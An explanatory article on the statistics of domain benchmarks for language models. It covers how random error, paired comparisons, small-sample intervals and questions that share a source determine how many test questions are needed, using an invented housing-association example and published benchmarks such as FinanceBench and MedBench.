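# How many questions and how much text a domain evaluation of language models needs

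## What a domain benchmark is, and why bigger is assumed to be better

A domain benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a scoring rule, for measuring how well a language model performs in one field, which may be as wide as medicine or as narrow as the affairs of a single university. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. General benchmarks test models on many subjects, but a hospital or a bank usually wants a narrower test, since a model with a high general score may still misread a prescription or a balance sheet.

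Builders of domain benchmarks have tended to assume that more questions, and more text behind them, make a better test. This assumption resembles a well-documented finding about training, that more data makes a better model. But a test measures a model rather than improving it, so the training finding does not by itself show that a larger test is better.

### From source text to score

In an invented example, a housing association wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about its rules. Staff gather the source text, called the corpus, which consists of the standard lease, the repairs policy, the fee schedule and about forty notices. From it they write 200 questions, such as "How many weeks' notice must a tenant give before moving out?" Then they write the answer key. For this question, they record four weeks and the lease clause that supports it. They put all 200 questions to two models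 and mark each answer against the key. Model A scores 82%, with 164 correct answers, and Model B scores 79%, with 158.

Real benchmarks go through the same steps with more people and more documents. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) started from 361 public filings by 40 companies that trade in the United States. Annotators wrote 1,323 questions and asked 25 standard questions about each of 37 companies, which added 925 more. For the other 7,983, annotators extracted up to 18 figures, such as revenue and net income, from each annual report, and a program used templates to turn those figures and the ratios between them into questions with answers. Each of the 10,231 questions comes with a passage that supports its answer.

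Islam and colleagues used 150 of these questions for scoring, fifty of each kind. Experts checked 2,400 answers by hand, covering 16 combinations of model and set-up. Multiple-choice questions avoid this work because a program can compare the chosen letter with the key. For free-text answers, many benchmark builders now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers.

### How a score can mislead

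Model A's 82% is its score on the 200 questions that staff happened to write. They might have written 200 different questions that were just as fair, and Model A might have scored 79% and Model B 83%. This variation is called random error. It can push a score up or down, and it tends to average out as the number of questions grows. Many models also add some randomness by answering the same question differently on different occasions.

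Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time. If the fee schedule in the association's corpus is last year's, the answer key marks a model wrong for giving the current deposit, and every further question from that schedule repeats the error. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate subfields, had a similar problem. Some annotators had trusted the answers on exercise websites, and the team later spent a good deal of time and money correcting them. Several leading models often gave the same wrong answers as the websites, down to the faulty working, so an uncorrected key would have marked those answers correct. The team took this as a sign that text from the sites had leaked into the models' training data.

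Reliability and validity describe the test as a whole. Reliability is how similar the scores or rankings would be if someone repeated the evaluation with new questions, answers or scorers. Validity is whether the score reflects the ability the test's builders say it measures. If the housing staff wrote 10,000 questions about the lease alone, Model A might score close to 82% on every new batch, and the test would be very reliable. But if tenants mostly ask about broken boilers, the test would still be a poor guide to which chatbot to install.

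Both problems turn up in medical testing. For *MedBench*, a Chinese medical benchmark, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked three senior doctors to rank five models' answers to the same 50 questions. Two doctors put ChatGPT first, while the third preferred a model named PULSE, by 227 points to 195. Some of the same researchers later raised the problem of validity. In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that single questions with complete case descriptions give limited evidence of whether a model can work safely in a clinic, where information can be late, incomplete or contradictory. Adding more questions of that kind would not have met this objection. Their redesigned test covers 63 tasks and withholds, delays or contradicts evidence to see where a model's reasoning breaks down.

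### What training showed about scale

During training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually follows. A scaling law is a formula that relates this loss to the amount of data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or the amount of computation.

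Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power of each of the three quantities, so long as the other two are not holding the model back. For data the law is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

where D is the number of training tokens and D_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94. The exponent for parameters is 0.076, so doubling them multiplies the loss by 0.95, and for computation it is 0.050. These are small gains for large outlays: ten times the data lowers the loss by about 20%. But they were steady, and the trends in the study spanned more than six orders of magnitude.

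*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) put the law in a form that includes a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term is the loss added by having a limited model, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, however much data it had, because natural text is partly unpredictable.

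The analysis also implied that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. So the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as an earlier model with 280 billion parameters but far more text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for the older model, which helps explain why researchers came to trust scale.

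Scaling laws are less reliable than the word "law" suggests. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 fitted a power law to their trends, while only 19 supplied their analysis code. Small choices in training and fitting changed the conclusions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts larger runs less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

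### How the idea reached testing

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, write that domain benchmarks often follow "the principle of data scaling", relying on large corpora or long question lists for broad coverage. They criticize this practice and propose Comp-Comp as an explicit challenge to it, but the way builders describe their benchmarks supports the claim to a fair degree. Liu and colleagues present MedBench, with 300,901 questions, as the "currently largest evaluation dataset". The subtitle of *SuperGPQA* begins "Scaling LLM Evaluation", and the paper compares its question count with those of two earlier tests of hard academic questions, GPQA (448) and MMLU-Pro (12,032). *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the medical count to more than 700,000.

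These builders mostly argue that a larger benchmark covers more specialties. Broad coverage is a reasonable goal, but it does not establish a scaling law. A scaling law for training relates the amount of data to a measurable loss. A benchmark has no single comparable measure, so there is no curve to predict how much another thousand questions would improve it.

The field has not settled on a size for domain benchmarks. *ChatCounselor* (2023) introduced Counseling Bench, which has 229 open-ended questions on mental health. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) has 537 questions written by financial experts. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) compares datasets ranging from 100 examples about a single Apple filing to TAT-QA, which has 16,552 questions about the tables and text in financial reports.

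The largest figure in the comparison by Chen and colleagues is 70,000 questions, for a Chinese medical set named CMtMedQA, but this mistakenly counts the training data instead of the test questions. *Zhongjing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the set, describes about 70,000 doctor-patient dialogues for training a model and a separate 1,000 for testing it. *DPF-CM* (2025) also gives the test set as 1,000 items.

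| Benchmark | Field | Size | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | Finance | 150 | Scored sample from 10,231 questions | Islam and colleagues |
| Counseling Bench | Mental health | 229 | Open-ended questions | *ChatCounselor* |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | Finance | 537 | Expert questions | *Finance Agent Benchmark* |
| CMtMedQA | Medicine | 1,000 | Test dialogues, apart from 70,000 for training | Yang and colleagues |
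| DISC-Law-Eval | Law | 2,863 | Questions of several types | Chen and colleagues |
| MedBench (2024) | Medicine | 8,913 | Test sample from 300,901 questions | Liu and colleagues |
| PolyBench | One university | 24,883 | Questions of several types | Chen and colleagues |
| SuperGPQA | 285 subfields | 26,529 | Multiple-choice questions | *SuperGPQA* |
| MedBench v4 | Medicine | Over 700,000 | Pool for rotating samples | Ding and colleagues |

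A benchmark can advertise far more questions than are used to score models. FinanceBench scored models on about 1.5% of its questions and MedBench on about 3%. MedBench v4 also counts the same question with its options reordered as a separate item, so it may have fewer distinct questions than items. PolyBench, which the critics of data scaling built, is larger than most of the sets they compare it with.

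The size of the corpus can vary independently of the number of questions. According to *AgenticRAG* (2026), FinanceBench's 150 public questions draw on 84 documents totaling about 9.8 million tokens, or roughly 65,000 tokens of source text per question. A builder could double the number of documents without adding any questions.

### Four claims inside one assumption

The scaling assumption is the belief that a domain evaluation keeps getting better as its question set and corpus grow. "Better" can mean several things, and the assumption consists of four claims that can each be true or false independently of the others.

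1. More questions reduce random error. If the housing association asks 2,000 questions in place of 200, the luck of the draw should matter less to Model A's score.
2. More questions cover more of the domain. This depends on where the new questions fall. Another 1,800 about the lease would leave the repairs policy as untested as before.
3. More source text makes the questions more representative. The association could add ten years of meeting minutes to its corpus. Whether the questions would then look more like what tenants ask is far from obvious, since tenants seldom ask about minutes.
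4. The gain continues at any size. On this claim the 20,000th question is still worth writing, and so is the 200,000th.

The first claim is statistical and the easiest to check. The second and third depend on how a builder picks questions and documents, and a count doesn't show that. The fourth is the boldest, and evidence from training supports it less than its defenders might hope. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten eventually, and they found diminishing returns whenever data grew while the model stayed the same size. The later formula has a built-in floor. If benchmarks did behave like training runs, a builder should expect each extra question to add less than the last, and some error to remain however many there were.

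### Why the answer matters

Good questions are expensive because they take expert time. *SuperGPQA* used more than 80 expert annotators, who spent over half an hour on each suspicious question they reviewed. At that rate, a thousand questions take more than 500 hours. For *Finance Agent Benchmark*, a second expert had to check the calculations and content of all 537 questions. Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with a background in finance, and five of them left early over the quality of their work. Where people mark the answers, the cost also rises with every model tested. If 500 questions would have been enough, a builder who writes 10,000 has spent money that could have gone on checking the answer key.

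Too few questions, or the wrong ones, can do even more harm, because people act on the scores. Ding and colleagues offer MedBench v4 to hospitals for choosing and buying models, and suggest that regulators could use it to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. In its 2025 results for plain language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 62.5 points out of 100, followed by Grok 4 with 60.9. The team ran each question three times, which gives some idea of how much a model's answers vary, but did not formally test the differences between models for statistical significance. A hospital that picks the leader is relying on a gap of 1.6 points, and it cannot tell from the size of the question pool whether a fresh set of questions would rank the two models in the same order.

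## How random error falls as questions are added

A hospital that compares two models 1.6 points apart needs to know how much each score might change with a new set of questions. Statistical methods can estimate this if the questions resemble a random draw from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its theory of model testing on that assumption. The population is imaginary, and for the housing association it would contain every question that the same staff might have written from the same documents in the same way. Model A's 82% on the 200 actual questions is an estimate of its true accuracy over that whole population.

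### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy, p. Its derivation starts with the variance of the score on one question, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. This variance is the average squared distance between the score and p. A score of 1 has probability p and is 1 − p away from p, while a score of 0 has probability 1 − p and is p away. So the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

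Variances of independent scores add, so the total of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root brings this back to the scale of accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows the true p, so evaluators use the measured accuracy instead. For Model A, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or 2.7 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy, from about 77% to 87%. If the staff repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

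For a model that scores 70%, the formula gives these figures:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 53.6% to 86.4% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 61.0% to 79.0% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 66.0% to 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 68.7% to 71.3% |

The standard error of a benchmark score follows a power law in the number of questions, n, and is proportional to n^−1/2. Doubling the questions multiplies the standard error by 0.71. This is a much steeper fall than in the scaling law for training data, where doubling the text multiplied the loss by about 0.94. The standard error also continues to fall toward zero as questions are added.

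Even so, the returns diminish quickly. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. At 70% accuracy, adding 1,000 questions lowers the standard error of a 1,000-question test by 0.4 percentage points, but that of a 20,000-question test by less than 0.01. So although adding questions reduces random error at any test size in principle, the reduction on a large test is too small to be of much use to anyone paying for the questions.

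The standard error also depends on the model's accuracy, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.7 points for one that scores 95%. When answers can earn partial credit, evaluators should use the observed variance of the scores instead of p(1 − p). Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used p(1 − p) for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

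The formula was derived for independent questions. Ten questions about one lease clause provide less information than ten about different clauses, so the formula underestimates the error for questions about the same clause. It also covers only random error, so it doesn't show whether a test is entirely about the lease.

### Question noise and answer noise

Part of the luck lies in which questions the staff happened to write, and part in what the model happened to answer. Miller separates them by writing the score on question i as

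s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over a great many attempts, and ε_i is the departure from that average on one attempt. Question noise comes from differences in x_i, because a fresh set of questions could be easier or harder. Answer noise comes from ε_i. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the names data noise and prediction noise for the same two things. The variance of the overall score is their sum, divided by the number of questions:

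Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is the variance of the question averages, and E[σ²] is the variance of the answers to a single question, averaged over all questions. Adding questions reduces the random error from both. Asking the model each question K times and averaging the results replaces E[σ²] with E[σ²]/K but does not change Var(x).

In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so answer noise makes up two thirds of the total variance. Two answers per question cut the total by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. The limit is a cut of two thirds, however many answers are sampled. If the model answers a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning, an evaluator can reach this limit without repeats by using the probability the model assigns to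 the correct letter as the score.

Models differ in how much of their random error comes from variation in their answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real software. They tested three models, each with two programs for using tools and at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the same tasks, and the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

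In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the ten runs. The formula for 500 tasks gives a single run a standard error of 2.1 points. Variance is the square of these figures, so answer noise accounts for a little under a quarter of the total variance, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at the median level of noise they found, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per model, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those run counts are for detecting an improvement on the same 500 tasks, which may not hold on 500 new ones.

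Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise. At zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so it always passes a true-or-false question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time and always fails one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. In the evenly spread example, this raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, but all of it is now question noise, which asking each question repeatedly cannot reduce.

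Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero. Some answer noise also remained at zero, because details such as rounding and the grouping of requests can change which token a model picks. One model's ten scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

While unused questions remain, a new question reduces random error at least as much as another answer to an old one. Suppose an evaluator can afford B answers in total and collects K answers to each of n questions, so that n = B/K. The variance is then (K × Var(x) + E[σ²]) / B, which is smallest when K is 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) confirms this on MMLU, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times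 led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from using up the questions first and then varying the wording of the prompts.

Planning which outputs to run can reduce random error more than choosing them at random. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per model configuration between new tasks and repeated runs on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

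A domain benchmark often has few questions. An expert may need half an hour to check each one, while a model can answer it ten more times in minutes. Repeating questions then makes sense, even though a repeat reduces random error less than a new question would. An LLM judge adds some noise, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that most of the noise in tests of two small models came from the models' answers.

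### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most people who read a benchmark want to know which model is better. If Models A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two models score 82% and 79% on 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.0 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −5 to +11, so the results don't show which model is ahead.

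But both models answered the same 200 questions, so the evaluator can use a paired comparison, subtracting B's score from A's on each question and calculating the standard error of these differences. Suppose both models were right on 148 questions and both wrong on 26, while A alone was right on 16 and B alone on 10. The difference is zero on the 174 questions where the models scored the same. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.5 points, and the interval narrows to about −2 to +8.

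That interval still includes zero. If the models had disagreed on only six questions, with A right on all six, the gap would again be 3 points, but the standard error would be 1.2 and the interval would exclude zero. The same gap on the same number of questions can therefore be much stronger evidence of a real difference on one benchmark than on another. A reader who sees only the overall scores cannot distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

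Pairing works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. A set that happens to be easy raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared increase. In Miller's notation, pairing lowers the variance of the gap by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance measures how closely the two models' question averages rise and fall together. Pairing requires no extra model runs, since both models have already answered the questions.

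Miller illustrates the result with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, and Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. Galleon's lead is smaller but more convincing, because its interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points excludes zero, while Dreadnought's result could be anything from a deficit of 1.0 point to a lead of 7.2.

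Wang measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a gap of 11 points to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The combination does so well because pairing cancels much of the question noise but none of the answer noise, since each model's random errors are independent of the other's. Wang found that the noise left after pairing usually comes more from the answers than from the questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part. This is compatible with the MMLU result, where the questions contributed most of the noise, because that result concerned one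 model's score rather than the difference between two models' scores.

Wang's rule of thumb is that on many benchmarks, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The invented housing figures fit this rule, at 2.5 and 2.7 points. By the same rule, the 1.6-point lead at the top of the MedBench v4 results would need roughly 3,500 independent right-or-wrong questions to pass the 5% threshold. The rule fails in some cases, such as when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions. Wang studied only tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and did not correct for related questions.

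Averaging over many answers also means that the test compares the models' underlying success rates rather than single answers. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of success on every true-or-false question and another has a 61% chance. With enough repeats, the test will almost certainly detect the gap, but a user who asks each question once would hardly notice it. A user who asked each question many times and took the majority answer would get nearly every question right with either model. A statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter, so a buyer has to decide separately how large a gap would justify switching models.

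Comparing more than two models raises the risk of finding a difference that does not exist. Four models form six pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one error would be 26%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to this case by fitting one statistical model to all the scores, and tests it on six language models and 1,497 questions.

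### How many questions a comparison takes

A builder can use the same quantities to calculate how large a test needs to be before writing it. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) estimated how often a new set of search topics of the same size would reverse the ranking of two search engines, and found higher error rates than they had expected. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that on the three smallest test sets they examined, the average improvement researchers claimed was smaller than the test could reliably detect.

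Miller's formula for the number of questions, assuming a paired comparison, is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The minimum detectable difference, δ, is the smallest true gap the builder wants to detect. The question noise left after pairing is ω², the variance of x_A − x_B. The answer noise is σ_A² for model A and σ_B² for model B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per question. The builder can estimate these variances from an earlier test or a small pilot.

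The two z terms reflect the accepted risks of declaring a gap that doesn't exist and of missing one that does. For a 5% risk of the first error, z_α/2 is 1.96, so the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Because measured gaps vary around the true one, a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be missed about half the time. To detect the gap 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap must be larger by z_β, which is 0.84 standard errors. The total is 2.80, and its square is 7.85, compared with 3.84 for 1.96 alone. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% therefore takes about twice as many questions.

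In Miller's main example, δ is 0.03, ω² is 1/9 and there is no answer noise. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting a 1-point gap under the same assumptions would take nine times as many questions as the 3-point gap, or about 8,700.

The round figure of 1,000 depends heavily on the inputs. Miller intends ω² = 1/9 to describe two models whose question averages are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions actually give 1/12, and about 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. Leaving out answer noise matters far more, as the requirements for a 3-point gap at 80% power show:

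| Assumption | Variance of one paired difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5, no answer noise | 0.083 | about 727 |
| Correlation of one third, no answer noise | 0.111 | about 969 |
| The same, with ten noisy answers per question | 0.144 | about 1,260 |
| The same, with one noisy answer per question | 0.444 | about 3,880 |
| Wang's rule of thumb, models near 70% | 0.21 | about 1,830 |
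| Wang's rule of thumb, models near 90% | 0.09 | about 785 |

The noisy rows use Miller's figure of 1/6 for each model's answer noise. Wang's rule is based on measurements of real models, so it is probably the better guide for a test that asks each question once. Under that rule, a test of models with middling accuracy needs closer to 2,000 questions than 1,000.

For a benchmark that already exists, the evaluator can turn the formula around:

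δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Miller applies this to a test of 198 questions, with ω² at 1/9 and each model's answer noise at 1/6. The variance inside the brackets is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 0.444, with one answer per question, and 1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60, or 0.144, with ten. Miller reports that the minimum detectable difference falls from 13.2 points to 7.5, although conventional rounding gives 13.3 and 7.6.

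Ten answers to each of the 198 questions can thus detect as small a gap as one answer to each of about 609 questions. The builder collects 1,782 extra answers from each model instead of writing 411 more questions. For expert questions, that is usually worthwhile, but even with unlimited answers, the minimum detectable difference cannot fall below 6.6 points unless the builder adds questions.

### When the test is small

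All of these calculations rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this increasingly matters because specialist tests are often small. They cite CUAD, a legal dataset of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build.

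Researchers checked the usual confidence intervals on simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

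The usual interval is weak because it puts the measured accuracy into p(1 − p). A model that scores unusually high by luck also gets a small standard error, so its interval is both too high and too narrow. The effect is strongest near 0% and 100%. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the usual interval on 100 questions contains the true value only about 88% of the time, by exact calculation. The interval can also extend above 100%, as it did for some models on a 20-question test of tool use.

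The problem is clearest with a perfect score. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the measured p is 1, the standard error is zero, and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model that gets one question in ten wrong on average would answer all 30 correctly about 4% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which compares the observed score with each possible true accuracy, using the standard error that accuracy would produce. For a model that answers all 30 questions correctly, the interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. If the model's true accuracy were 90%, the standard error would be 5.5 points and a perfect score would be 1.8 standard errors away, which is close enough to keep 90% in the interval. If its true accuracy were 85%, a perfect score would be 2.3 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 85%.

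The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and then updates on the results. After 30 right answers and no wrong ones, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(31, 1) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. In the simulations, both methods produced intervals that contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all four sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians call "exact", is conservative and tends to be wider than necessary.

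Perfect scores occur on larger tests too. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of whether models format text correctly, uses Wilson intervals because the usual interval shrinks to a single point when the pass rate is 100%. For a perfect score on 180 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

The choice of interval matters much less for scores in the middle of the scale. For 70 correct answers out of 100, the usual interval runs from 61.0% to 79.0% and Wilson's from 60.4% to 78.1%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of questions, but they don't give an exact size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to calculate and no worse on large tests, so evaluators have little reason to risk using the usual method.

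The Wilson interval applies to a single accuracy, so comparing models requires a different method. For two models tested on the same small set of questions, only the Bayesian methods in the simulations had reliable coverage, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a version that takes the pairing into account. Bayesian results depend on the starting assumption, however. When they generated true accuracies that clustered around 83% but still assumed that all accuracies were equally likely, the intervals for a single model were too wide, though less so as questions were added.

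A better interval measures the uncertainty more accurately but does not remove it. For a model that answers 21 of 30 questions correctly, Wilson's interval still runs from 52% to 83%.

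## Questions that share a source count for less

The formulas for random error assume that questions are independent, but they seldom are, because builders who find a useful document usually write several questions about it. Suppose the housing association's staff write ten questions about the clause on ending a tenancy. A model will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the clause. After the first few answers the rest are fairly predictable, so they add little to what staff know about the model.

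The shared source can be a passage, a document, a software project or a template. A template is a question with blanks that a program fills with different names and numbers. It can produce thousands of variants, but a model that can't work out the late fee on a rent of 800 will usually fail on a rent of 950 too.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the scores are within a source. It is the share of the variance in question scores that comes from differences between sources:

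ρ = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

At ρ = 0, two questions from the same source are no more alike than any other two, and at ρ = 1, the model gets either all the questions from a source right or all of them wrong. For sources of equal size, ρ is also the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same source.

Suppose a test has V questions from each of R sources, and the model's true accuracy is p. The total score on one source has a variance made up of V separate variances of p(1 − p) each, plus V(V − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each. These add up to Vp(1 − p)[1 + (V − 1)ρ]. The sources are independent of one another, so the same steps as for single questions give

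Var(score) = p(1 − p)/(RV) × [1 + (V − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance for RV independent questions. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which shared sources multiply that variance. The name "design effect" comes from survey research, where interviewing several members of one household causes the same problem.

If the association's 200 questions cover 40 clauses with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. Multiplying Model A's standard error by the square root of 2.2 raises it from 2.7 points to 4.0. The 95% interval around its 82% widens from 77–87% to 74–90%.

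Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would produce the same standard error:

n_eff = RV / (1 + (V − 1)ρ)

For the association this is 200/2.2, or about 91. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated attempts at one problem.

As V grows, the denominator grows almost in proportion to the numerator, so n_eff approaches a limit of R/ρ. However many questions staff write about the association's 40 clauses, those questions are worth at most about 133 independent ones, and the standard error can't fall below 3.3 points. The next table shows the same effect for 100 sources. Qiu, a statistician, measured the table's higher value of ρ for templates of school mathematics problems.

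| Questions per source | Total questions | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 182 | 115 |
| 5 | 500 | 357 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 131 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 135 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,000 | 135 |

At ρ = 0.74, going from 100 questions to 10,000 adds the equivalent of only 35 independent questions. At ρ = 0.1, the extra questions add far more, though the first few from each source still add the most information.

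Repeating the same question is the extreme case. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) put 225 scenarios about cultural values to 20 language models, most of which answered each scenario 30 times at temperature zero. The answers hardly varied, so counting a model's answers as 6,750 independent observations would have made the standard error about 5.5 times (the square root of 30) too small. Repeated ratings from LLM judges also add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between one and two independent ratings on one of its datasets.

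### Clustered standard errors

Once the results are in, an evaluator can measure the effect of shared sources directly. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions that share a source. If a model scores above its average on both questions in a pair, or below it on both, their product is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within a source are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. The formula also works when some sources have more questions than others.

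Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below gives the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Sources | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Roughly equivalent independent questions |
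|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to only about a third as many independent questions. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's error bars for reading tests are probably too narrow.

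To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same method to the difference between their scores on each question. In Miller's invented example, Dreadnought leads Galleon by 2.7 points on MGSM. With ordinary standard errors, the interval for that lead would exclude zero, but the clustered interval runs from −0.7 to +6.1 points.

The correction doesn't always matter. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests how much an LLM judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Its items come in small groups, such as 250 factual statements from 125 records, and resampling whole records instead of single items changed none of its conclusions. But for two tasks, a script had ignored the field that recorded each item's source and reported ordinary intervals as clustered ones, which is a reason to check that the source labels are being used. When a benchmark has no source labels, an evaluator can group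 questions by text similarity, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does.

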